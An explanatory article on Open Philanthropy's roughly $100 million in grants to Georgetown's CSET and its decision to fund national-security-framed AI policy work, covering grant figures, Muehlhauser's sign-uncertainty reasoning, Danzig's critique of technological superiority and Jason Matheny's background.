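# National-security framing and catastrophic-risk concerns in AI policy work funded by effective altruists

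## Who funded what, and what do the terms mean?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C., that studies how new technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI), affect national and international security. It opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation close to the effective altruism movement. By the end of 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $100 million to CSET. Nearly all of that money came from a programme on risks from advanced AI, whose staff worried most about global catastrophe. CSET wrote for people who make defence, intelligence and foreign policy, and used their vocabulary. Critics have since charged that this work fed rivalry between the United States and China, and that the vocabulary hid the funder's aims.

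### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its supporters have funded malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, among other causes. One branch of the movement prioritizes catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm on a global scale, up to human extinction.

The argument for that priority is usually based on expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose an event would kill all eight billion people alive, and a project lowers its probability by one in a thousand. In expectation the project saves eight million lives, more than most health charities could hope to save. The number is far larger if we also count the generations that would never be born. But nobody can observe a change of one in a thousand in the probability of something that has never happened.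 The funder, Coefficient Giving (2025), formerly Open Philanthropy, concedes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less informative for such goals. Its staff instead choose intermediate goals and compare grants by judgement.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017, but most of its money still came from Tuna and Moskovitz. For most of its history, its employees worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). They investigated possible grants and "recommended" them to Good Ventures, whose *Grants Database* lists the results. Together the two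 organisations have given away more than $4 billion.

Some of the money went directly to the EA movement. In February 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended $7.5 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations (*Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2021)*). It filed the grants under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Here and in AI policy, capacity building means paying for people, institutions and knowledge that can be useful later, rather than campaigning for a particular policy now.

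On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. By then it was also advising other donors, who gave more than $100 million through it in 2024 and over twice that in 2025, but many outsiders still thought it was another name for Good Ventures. The word "Open" also fit less well than it had in 2014, when the founders chose the name and staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts. Coefficient Giving says that practice "didn't scale well". All the grants to CSET date from before the name change.

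### What the funder feared from AI

Open Philanthropy started work on AI safety in 2015, seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its central concept was transformative AI, which it defined as AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. The definition is based on AI's effects, so it leaves open how such a system would work and whether it would resemble a human mind. In 2016, Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, recall that the estimate felt very bold at the time. The organisation was concerned about the worst cases, but they stress that it expected AI to turn out well on balance, and still does.

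Berger, the organisation's chief executive, and Oehlsen sort those cases by how the harm comes about. People might misuse AI, for example to design a pathogen deadlier than any in nature or to entrench an authoritarian government. Humanity might lose control of AI agents after handing over decisions faster than it can safely manage. Military and information systems might also change so quickly that a crisis between states escalates before anyone can react. Such escalation is already a security problem in the ordinary sense, but loss of control has no obvious place in a defence ministry's work.

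"Frontier risk" is a newer term for risk from the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. It became common in policy only in 2023, so the idea appears under other names in earlier documents.

### Two kinds of institution

A funder with these worries can support openly risk-focused institutions, meaning those that state catastrophic or existential risk from AI as a reason they exist. Existential risk covers human extinction and comparably permanent disasters. One example is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012 to study threats of extinction from present or future technology.

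National-security framing means presenting an issue as a matter of a state's safety, military strength or position against rivals. Someone worried about catastrophe sees an AI system that behaves unpredictably as an early sign of what a far more powerful system might do, while an analyst at a security think tank sees a weapon that a commander cannot trust or a weakness that an adversary could exploit. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), founded in Washington in 2007, is one such think tank. Its staff work on terrorism, the future of the US military and war games against China, and they took up AI as another subject that affects American security.

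Open Philanthropy funded both AI policy work framed around national security and work focused on catastrophic risk. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $176,000 for the Future of Life Institute and $50,000 for AI Impacts in November 2020. Both groups were open about their interest in extreme risks from AI. These figures are single grants, not total funding for either organisation or for openly risk-focused work as a whole.

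### CSET and its grants

CSET is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had been Assistant Director of National Intelligence and head of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Before that, he had worked for years in global health. The founding team listed on Open Philanthropy's grant page included Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, who had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security; William Hannas, who had been the chief analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise; and Helen Toner, the director of strategy, who had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy and had then lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI. The centre aimed to assess technological developments in countries that interest US policymakers,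 write reports and briefings with practical options, and train people for policy jobs. According to the EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it planned to focus on AI and security for its first two years, particularly national competitiveness and flows of talent and knowledge. Murdick became director in 2021, after Matheny left for the White House, and Toner now runs the centre.

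Open Philanthropy made four grants to CSET between 2019 and 2021.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Launch of CSET, over five years | Risks from advanced AI |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support | Risks from advanced AI |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years | Risks from advanced AI |
| August 2021 | $3,330,000 | Project on dual-use research in the biosciences, over three years | Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness |
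| Total | $105,250,000 | | |

General support is money an organisation may spend on its work as it sees fit. Dual-use research could serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Open Philanthropy hoped that the biosciences project would inform policymakers about the security implications of such research. Good Ventures describes the $8 million as an addition to the original grant, especially for work on security and AI. The $8 million can be dated to January 2021 because Open Philanthropy's page on the larger supplement refers to "our January 2021 support".

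The three AI grants total $101.92 million. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported a lower figure, $97 million for 2019 to 2021, without a breakdown. The launch grant and the two grants of August 2021 total $97.25 million, so the newspaper probably counted the $3.33 million biosecurity grant and missed the $8 million AI grant. CSET announced in 2021 that its main funder was adding $42 million, for a total of more than $100 million from 2019 to 2025. The two August grants, of $38.92 million and $3.33 million, explain that addition, since they total $42.25 million.

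Open Philanthropy was never CSET's only donor, though the others gave far less. According to CSET's announcement of Hewlett's renewed support, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation committed $5 million over five years to the CyberAI Project, which covers AI and cybersecurity. The Public Interest Technology University Network also contributed. By August 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Interviewed for *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025* in The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, Murdick called the first grant "basically a risk" and the new one a validation of the centre's work.

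### Other security-minded grantees

CSET was the largest of several such investments. CNAS received $4,816,710 over three years for work on AI policy and governance, according to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes a much smaller grant of $101,187 over 18 months for a CNAS working group with experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe. The group was to look into confidence-building measures for military AI, which are steps states take to avoid miscalculation and unintended conflict.

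The RAND Corporation, which Matheny now heads, is another Open Philanthropy grantee. It is a research organisation that has worked for the US Defense Department for decades. Berger and Oehlsen mention RAND when they explain that they fund people who disagree with one another. RAND researchers found that the language models available at the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack, while another group funded by Open Philanthropy found that such models could help untrained people develop new pathogens.

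Some grants in the biosecurity programme also funded security work. George Washington University received $450,000 in August 2021 for an "Innovation in National Security Fellowship", and the Council on Strategic Risks received $2.05 million in November 2020 for work on preventing biological weapons.

### Timeline

- 2015: Open Philanthropy begins to fund work on AI safety.
- 2016: Open Philanthropy estimates a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI will arrive by 2036.
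- 2018: The US Congress creates the National Security Commission on AI, on which Matheny serves as a commissioner.
- January 2019: Open Philanthropy awards the $55 million to launch CSET. Georgetown announces the new centre on 28 February, and Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, publishes a notice the same day (Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*).
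- January 2021: CSET receives the $8 million supplement. Two months later Matheny joins the Biden White House, where he stays until June 2022.
- August 2021: Open Philanthropy awards $38.92 million for general support and $3.33 million for the biosciences project.
- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced semiconductors to China.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
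- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, an openly risk-focused body in San Francisco, publishes a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hundreds of professors and the leaders of major AI companies sign it.
- February 2024: A critic writing in a socialist magazine blames effective altruists, and CSET in particular, for escalating economic hostility toward China (Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024)).
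- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- April 2026: The Washington Examiner publishes documents on how Matheny, once in the White House, brought in a colleague from CSET to help with AI policy.

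## Why did the funder pay for research, people and advice before it had policies to propose?

Nearly two years after it paid to launch CSET, Open Philanthropy still had no concrete list of goals for AI policy. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance grantmaking, explained why in a December 2020 post, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He thought the stakes were enormous, but he could not tell which policies would help and suspected that some would do harm, so he preferred to fund research, people and advice first. The post is partly a justification after the fact, because CSET already had its launch grant.

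### From catastrophe to intermediate goals

Muehlhauser uses "AI governance" to mean the norms, laws, politics and institutions that affect what AI does to society, inside companies as well as governments. His goal in this field was to raise the odds that transformative AI turns out well, especially by reducing the risk of catastrophe. This priority came from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. He would still fund people with no interest in transformative AI if he thought their work had a decent chance of improving the odds of a good outcome.

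In one of his examples of a catastrophe, which involves quite limited AI systems, the United States and Russia automate key parts of nuclear command and control, and this causes a large nuclear war that neither intended. He says this is only one scenario and hopes it is very unlikely.

"Reduce the risk of catastrophe" is too vague to act on, so a funder needs intermediate goals that are more specific but still broader than a particular project. In global health, "develop cheaper malaria vaccines" would be such a goal. Choosing these goals for AI was difficult. One candidate was tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might give the lead to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Another was faster AI development generally. The resulting economic growth might make politics less zero-sum, but there would be less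 time to develop and test safeguards.

In both cases Muehlhauser was unsure whether a funder could achieve the goal, which is a familiar problem in philanthropy. He was also unsure whether achieving it would have a positive or negative effect, which he calls sign uncertainty.

### What a chance of harm does to a grant

Muehlhauser works through two imaginary grants of $1 million each, measured in units of some social benefit.

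| | Chance of no effect | Chance of −100 units | Chance of +100 units | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can only fail | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Can also do harm | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20 units | $50,000 |

The first grant has an expected benefit of (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units. The second has the same 40% chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing equally great harm, so its expected benefit is (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units, and each unit costs twice as much. Open Philanthropy only wanted to make grants above some minimum benefit per dollar. If that minimum were one unit per $40,000, it would make the first grant and turn down the second. The actual minimum for grants aimed at the long-term future was still under discussion in 2020.

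We can also use these figures to see why research might come first, though Muehlhauser does not. Suppose a study could reveal in advance whether the second grant would do harm. The funder would then decline the grant in the bad case, replacing the −100 with zero, and the expected benefit would return to 40 units. The study would be worth up to 20 units, as much as the grant's expected benefit without it. This assumes that a study can find the answer.

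Muehlhauser notes that any kind of giving can have this problem, but he had encountered it more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas, such as grants for technical work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their designers want.

### What the money bought

Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance tended to fall into four groups:

- Research on how AI might develop, which capabilities could be transformative, and which intermediate goals would help. The example is GovAI, a research group then at the University of Oxford.
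- Research and advocacy for the few goals that already looked good. The main one was "high assurance", meaning strong grounds for confidence that an advanced AI system will behave as intended, along with greater awareness of how hard this is to get.
- Field-building, such as scholarships and career advice for people who might work on AI policy.
- Training and advice for governments and companies, especially on subjects likely to matter for transformative AI. Muehlhauser names competition between great powers over technology as one such subject, and CSET and the Wilson Center, another Washington think tank, as grantees.

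The funder did have a limited programme, since it already supported advocacy for better assurance. Muehlhauser explained in a footnote that he left out other goals because his expectations about their effects were still changing a great deal. The post lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that were at least partly for AI governance. He roughly estimated that 22 of them, including the CSET grant, went almost entirely to that work.

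Muehlhauser also names work that he suspects had already improved the odds of a good outcome, regardless of who funded it. His examples include studies of how rivals might cooperate on AI, writing on how to prevent accidents under competition, data on semiconductor supply chains and the AI workforce, and the Wilson Center's seminars for congressional staff. Little of this work is about human extinction. He expected much of what he funded to deal with "more immediate, tractable issues", which he could accept because he was looking for effects on transformative AI and did not require grantees to write about it.

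### The example of Nunn–Lugar

Muehlhauser drew inspiration from a law from the end of the Cold War. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, over 600 metric tons of fissile material and more than a million people working at nuclear facilities. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, funded a task force on proliferation, for which Ash Carter and others wrote a report on who would control the arsenal. Shortly before publication, Carnegie's president arranged for Carter and his colleagues to present it to two senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar. After the meeting, Carter stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft a bill. The resulting Nunn–Lugar Act provided hundreds of millions of dollars and scientific expertise to help former Soviet states dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated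 more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

Muehlhauser uses the story only to show that technology governance can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. He says he is not comparing AI to loose nuclear weapons or calling for aggressive AI arms control.

The comparison has other limits. In a recollection that Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote, Carter and the former defence secretary William Perry wrote that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, so the foundations' report may have sped up a law that was coming anyway. It was also fairly clear in 1991 that securing warheads would reduce risk, whereas Open Philanthropy could name few goals for AI that were so clearly beneficial. But the value of preparation does carry over to AI. Carter could help write a bill that day because he already knew the subject.

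### Hits, misses and harm

Muehlhauser admits that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything in AI governance as effective as the work behind Nunn–Lugar. He accepts that risk under the organization's policy of hits-based giving. In a 2016 essay on the policy, Open Philanthropy said it was willing to support work that is more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value is high enough. A few enormous successes are supposed to make up for many failures, as in venture capital.

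The best-known hits in the essay are the crop research behind the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill. A less famous hit, the conservative legal movement in the United States, is closer to CSET. According to the political scientist Steven Teles, American conservatives funded long-term goals in the law with no way of predicting success, and ended up profoundly changing the legal profession. The essay includes these cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. This is a large reservation for policy work, because a donor can build an influential institution and still regret its influence.

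Hits-based giving can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but Muehlhauser acknowledges that it can tolerate fewer that do harm. On sign uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether a grant will do good or harm, he refers readers to *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), a philosophy paper by Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea. Effective altruists often argue that the best interventions do vastly more good than the average one. Kokotajlo and Oprea reply that the same arguments can support the existence of interventions that do vastly more harm.

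This matters for the worked example, where the harm is no bigger than the benefit. With the same probabilities, the second grant's expected benefit falls to zero if the harm is 200 units instead of 100, and to −20 if it is 300. The decision then depends on the worst case, which is usually what a funder knows least about.

The current version of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious in tone. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that nearly all ambitious grants carry some chance of a negative outcome, and it requires that the worst case be acceptable. It also suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. It counts policy advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19 among its disappointments, because the US government never authorized most of the proposed funding despite early momentum. That failure was harmless,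 but the worst case for a think tank would probably involve officials taking its bad advice.

### Why people rather than plans

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, whose research Open Philanthropy had funded since 2017, made a similar case a few months before Muehlhauser. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) divides the effect of research into two stages. Research first produces assets, such as technical solutions, strategic insight, competent advisers and the credibility and connections of experts. Those assets later help a chief executive, general, diplomat or head of state make an important decision well. Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than its written findings. This is a personal guess, and his own field would receive the funding.

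Dafoe's historical example is stronger. In 1913 H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and some of their consequences for world politics, and he helped physicists such as Leo Szilard see the danger early. But the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on things nobody could have planned for, including Soviet–American bargaining, espionage and the temperaments of particular officials. Dafoe concludes that any blueprint for international control of AI written many years ahead is almost certain to fail. He would rather have experts who can adapt and who have the trust of whoever holds power at the time.

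Muehlhauser reached much the same conclusion, though he was more openly frustrated. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, posted on the EA Forum in July 2021, he wrote that Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good grants in AI governance. One of the three bottlenecks he saw was a shortage of people. He estimated that there were only a few thousand committed longtermists in the world, and very few of them had the right skills. As a result, the vast majority of his grantmaking had supported people who, as far as he knew, did not sympathise with longtermism, and some may never have heard of it.

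He also lacked what he called strategic clarity. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced colleagues, and they agreed on very little, not even on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. Consensus might even have declined over the previous few years. Research could in principle settle such questions, but his third bottleneck was that useful projects were hard to define for researchers who did not think about the problem as longtermists do.

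The 2020 argument relied on research to show which goals were worth pursuing, but after several years of trying, Muehlhauser was not sure that the field had much more clarity than before. He advised sympathetic readers to build skills and credibility, "both deserved and perceived", for a future "AI crunch time" in which people would make the decisions that mattered most. He guessed that if this period came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years. He expected many of those decisions to come from technology and national-security policymakers in the United States, China and a few other places, and from AI companies with very large computing resources.

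### Is capacity neutral?

The case for capacity building assumes that a funder can prepare for a decision without taking a side on it. That is nearly true of scholarships, but a think tank has to publish work that its readers want. CSET's readers in government wanted help with problems they were already working on, and an analyst who provided it would get more meetings and perhaps a government job. Even if everyone acts in good faith, such a think tank makes policy recommendations from its first year, long before its funder has worked out which ones are good.

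Semiconductors are one example. When Muehlhauser listed the research that had most informed his thinking, he included CSET's work on chip supply chains "and related policy options". The US export controls on chips followed in October 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* counts CSET among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking when the US was settling on chips as a way to slow China down. If that is right, the funder's grant to CSET helped bring about the controls, and it was unclear whether either the grant or the controls would do more good than harm.

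Advice is a policy intervention too, because someone has to choose which officials to advise and on what. An accurate briefing on great-power competition in AI may reassure an official who feared that the other country was far ahead, or it may persuade an official who had never thought about the subject that the government must hurry. Accurate information can therefore raise or lower catastrophic risk. One reader of the 2021 post suggested that longtermists could surely agree that key decision-makers should be well equipped to make good decisions about AI. Muehlhauser answered that there was no consensus even on that goal, although some of the doubters thought it unimportant rather than harmful.

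There is a good reply to these objections, and Muehlhauser gave part of it in 2020. He acknowledged that even the examples he admired had probably helped only a little each, "typically with some remaining sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether they had done good or harm. His argument requires only that capacity building be less risky than campaigning for a law whose effects he could not predict. Officials were going to make decisions about AI whether or not Open Philanthropy paid anyone to advise them, and without its money they would have relied on whatever analysis others supplied. Researchers can also change their minds as evidence comes in, which is easier than getting Congress to repeal a law. And if a funder supports many groups that disagree, they are less likely all to be wrong in the same direction. Berger and Oehlsen say that Open Philanthropy gave its early grantees substantial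 freedom, and many of them did disagree with one another.

This is a convincing defence of funding capacity in general, but a weaker one of putting $55 million into one centre with one main audience. The protection that disagreement offers comes from spreading the money, and the largest grant spread it least. Giving grantees freedom also has a drawback. If CSET's advice had turned out to raise the risk, Open Philanthropy could have declined to renew its support but could not have withdrawn the advice. The usual measures of success, such as the number of reports, briefings and former staff in government, would have given little warning, because they go up whether the resulting policies are helpful or harmful.

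### Concrete proposals, 2022–2025

Still looking for strategic clarity, Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, to survey people who knew the field. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) reports that the researchers wrote to 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 responses. They asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 possible intermediate goals, and what overall plan they had for getting humanity safely through the arrival of transformative AI. The need for such a survey suggests that Open Philanthropy still had no settled programme in late 2022, more than a year after its last grants to CSET.

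Muehlhauser (2023) published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* on 17 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. In it, he recalls his earlier doubts, remarks that much has changed, and lists twelve measures that he thinks would reduce existential risk. The government would track advanced chips, require security features on them, license large clusters of them, and make sure that someone could shut a cluster down quickly in an emergency. Developers of the most capable models would need a licence, strong information security and independent testing, and would face export controls on the models. He also wanted public money for research on alignment and defensive information security, aviation-style incident reporting, clearer liability for harm, and a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could cooperate on safety.

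He presented the list as his own opinions, not Open Philanthropy's. He cautioned that none of the ideas was ready for immediate implementation or had received enough scrutiny, and that any of them might turn out to do net harm. He published them because recent advances in AI had led many people to ask him for policy ideas. Some of the proposed rules would apply to the AI company Anthropic, and he disclosed that he sat on its board, unpaid and without shares.

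One footnote gives an example of sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether a policy would help or harm. Muehlhauser had deliberately left out "US boosting", such as subsidies for chip factories or AI research. He had weakly favoured such measures a year earlier, but by April 2023 he weakly expected them to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind again. He also omitted the existing export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which had "both pros and cons", though some of his own proposals might depend on them. If the head of the programme could change his mind within a year about whether to strengthen American AI, he had good reason not to campaign on the question in 2019, though someone advising the US government on technological competition can hardly avoid it.

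Open Philanthropy's leaders later gave a simpler explanation. Berger and Oehlsen write that the field was so new that there were few obvious interventions. They quote Muehlhauser's 2020 questions about regulation and acceleration, and say that the organisation responded by supporting academic research, setting up institutions to investigate possible policies, and training people. Capacity is still one of their three headings for AI grants, alongside two more specific ones, visibility into what new systems can do and safeguards against the worst cases. The safeguards work they find valuable includes bills intended to make large AI developers adopt safety and security practices, such as California's SB 53 and the bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act.

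## Why did the funder back a national-security think tank rather than an openly risk-focused one?

Open Philanthropy gave its reasons for the $55 million grant in 2019 on a public grant page. Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, reviewed the page but did not write it, and CSET's staff also reviewed it before publication. The page is good evidence of the arguments the funder would defend in public and in front of CSET, but the funder's staff may have had other reasons. Muehlhauser's notice of the launch gives no reasons and refers readers to the grant page.

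### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy expected more frequent demands for government action if AI research kept up its pace, and it thought that a large funding decision or a new regulation could greatly change AI's benefits and risks. It could not foresee the details of these decisions, so it wanted officials to have good information and advice when they made them.

That reasoning alone would justify advising almost any part of a government. Open Philanthropy chose defence and foreign policy because it thought the people working there often cared too much about technological superiority over rivals.

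Open Philanthropy thought that defence officials' preoccupation with superiority led them to neglect accidents and "emergent effects", which arise when machines, organisations or states interact in ways that nobody planned. Its examples of emergent effects were arms-race dynamics and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks early because it expects to lose its advantage by waiting. It counted accidents and emergent effects among the most important potential risks from advanced AI, and believed that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse. If so, defence officials were among the people most able to increase the risk, and a funder who wanted to reduce it had to find someone those officials would listen to.

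Open Philanthropy believed it had found the right person in Jason Matheny. Its staff had talked to leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking, and concluded that people in those fields respected him and thought him well informed. The staff also considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. They believed he broadly shared their interest in cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible, citing his years in global health and his part in founding New Harvest, a non-profit that supports research on growing meat from animal cells. They thought nobody else combined these qualities with such strong government experience. They called the grant the best chance they could expect for some time to fill one of the most important gaps they knew of in AI. It was also Open Philanthropy's largest grant up to that point, according to *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research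 group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019).

### Why superiority is not security

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, criticized the pursuit of technological superiority in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He accepts that the US military has strong reasons to want better technology than its adversaries, mainly because an opponent who expects to lose is less likely to attack. But this kind of deterrence only affects people who are deciding whether to attack, so it can't prevent a software fault, a misread sensor or a pathogen's escape from a laboratory. Danzig expects accidents, emergent effects and sabotage from technologies that are complex, opaque, new and interconnected. He concludes that the American national-security establishment will, on a number of occasions, lose control of what it creates.

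Danzig argues that pursuing superiority will probably increase the risk of losing control, because proliferation almost always follows soon after innovation. Many of the countries that catch up, he expects, will have lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. An American advance therefore leads to more dangerous systems run by less careful countries, and to more ways for those systems to interact.

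In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), Danzig illustrated the point with the outbreak of the First World War. The great powers had railways, telegraphs, mass mobilisation and quick-firing artillery, which nobody had used together on such a scale. A country that mobilised first could field a huge army before its neighbour was ready, so every government had a reason to move early. When the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia but not France, his generals said no, because changing Germany's especially intricate plans would throw the army into chaos.

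The Kaiser was what militaries now call the "human in the loop", the person with the final say, but he had very little to decide because the plan allowed for only one kind of war. The example also shows how an emergent effect differs from an accident. Nothing had to malfunction in 1914, because each country strengthened itself by mobilising faster, and the combined effect was to make all of them less safe.

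It is unclear how well the history supports the lesson. Helen Toner of CSET told much the same story about trains and mobilisation in her interview with Wiblin and Harris, but said she was not certain the causal account was accurate. Even if it is, we cannot infer from one war how likely AI is to cause another.

Danzig thinks nobody can reliably estimate the risks he describes, so he cannot show, and does not claim, that the added danger of accidents outweighs the protection that superiority provides. In his summary for CNAS, he recommends that the United States plan for accidents, design systems with their possible failure in mind, and work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, norms and treaties. The United States could do all of this while trying to stay ahead. Open Philanthropy's objection was similarly limited to the "single-minded" pursuit of superiority.

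Danzig addressed his report to the national-security community, and senior members of that community took part in the launch. The speakers CNAS announced for June 2018 included James Cartwright, a retired general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and officials from the research agencies of the Defense Department and the intelligence community. So a respected insider could already talk about "loss of control" to this audience, although Danzig mostly meant error by the phrase. Breaking Defense describes a military AI that turns hostile as an extreme case, and reports his view that simple error is far more likely. Open Philanthropy's fears about transformative AI went well beyond error, but its concerns and Danzig's overlapped enough for a funder to build on.

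### Matheny on extinction and on dangerous research

Matheny wrote about human extinction long before he ran an intelligence agency. He trained as a health economist and worked at the Center for Biosecurity on the risks of biological weapons and pandemics. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), he made the expected-value case for preventing extinction, counting all future human lives as part of the benefit.

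Matheny used asteroids as his worked example. He estimated that protection against a large asteroid would cost about $2.50 per year of life saved, according to a summary by the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival that had him on its advisory board. The figure is so low because the calculation includes people who have not been born. Counting only people now alive would give a much higher figure.

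In a related essay, Matheny wondered why cost-effectiveness analysts had paid so little attention to human extinction. He suggested that they might have thought it impossible, inevitable or beyond anyone's control, or thought the problems of method insuperable. *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction* (Sandberg, Matheny and Ćirković, 2008) brought the subject to a wider public in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It appeared the day before the first test of the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would create a black hole. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher central to research on existential risk, later cited Matheny's 2007 paper in *Existential Risk* for its argument that small risks of extinction matter.

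Matheny rose through IARPA from programme manager to director, a post he took up in 2015, according to the Computer History Museum's *Jason Matheny*. In a 2017 interview with Eaves (2017) for the Bulletin, he singled out biotechnology, cyber technology and AI as areas of particular concern. By then he was in a position to act on it. Danzig's report includes a checklist that Matheny used before starting a new research programme, and Breaking Defense prints it in full. In shortened form, it asks:

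- How long would a major rival need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it, and how long would a terrorist group with the resources of al-Qaeda in the 2000s need?
- If someone leaked, stole or copied the technology, would we regret having developed it? Would any advantage from being first last?
- How could foreign intelligence services misinterpret the programme, and how could we reduce that risk?
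- Can we develop defences before the offensive capability, or alongside it?
- Can we design the technology so that it is harder to steal, copy or mass-produce?
- Which critics from outside the programme could help to answer these questions?

The checklist closely follows Danzig's reasoning, since it assumes that secrecy will fail and that rivals will catch up. It also allows for the pursuit of ordinary national advantage. In The Cipher Brief's *Getting the Intelligence Edge with High Risk High Payoff Research*, Matheny explained that IARPA asked whether misuse of an invention could be catastrophic and whether the invention would give the United States an advantage over others. He seems to have regarded both as normal questions for an intelligence agency.

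Matheny's record strongly supports Open Philanthropy's belief that he shared its concerns. He had published the expected-value argument for preventing extinction eight years before the funder started work on AI safety. The funder based its view of his reputation among officials on conversations with people it did not name, but independent evidence also supports that view. Matheny (2023) recalled in *Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* that the Senate intelligence committee had appointed him to the National Security Commission on AI, and The Cipher Brief's *Jason Matheny* lists several intelligence-community awards.

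### A subject that officials already asked about

In July 2019 Toner discussed her choice of career on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in the EA movement. The host disclosed that CSET's biggest donor also supported 80,000 Hours. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that, among the possible subjects in AI policy, national security had always seemed to her "really important and relatively concrete and tractable". This was her personal reason for taking the job, but she had also advised grantmakers at Open Philanthropy on these questions.

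The subject was tractable partly because officials wanted help with it. Toner described people in Washington who had too many subjects to follow and no time to learn a technical one, and who found it hard to tell good analysis of AI from cliché. CSET could give them practical advice. One of its first projects looked at where AI researchers study and work and how immigration rules affect their movements. It planned to produce a list of specific changes to visa and green-card procedures. In 2019, it would have been hard to write equally specific recommendations for preventing the loss of control of an AI system that did not yet exist.

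Toner hoped to shape decisions that officials were going to make anyway, and did not expect CSET to steer the government towards a grand AI strategy. Her example was the Cuban Missile Crisis as described in Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson. In Caro's account, Robert Kennedy significantly influenced the outcome because he thought more about civilians than the others in the room did. Toner admitted that the comparison was "kind of grandiose", but it fairly describes the grant's purpose, which was to bring someone who worried about accidents and arms races into discussions where most people worried about falling behind.

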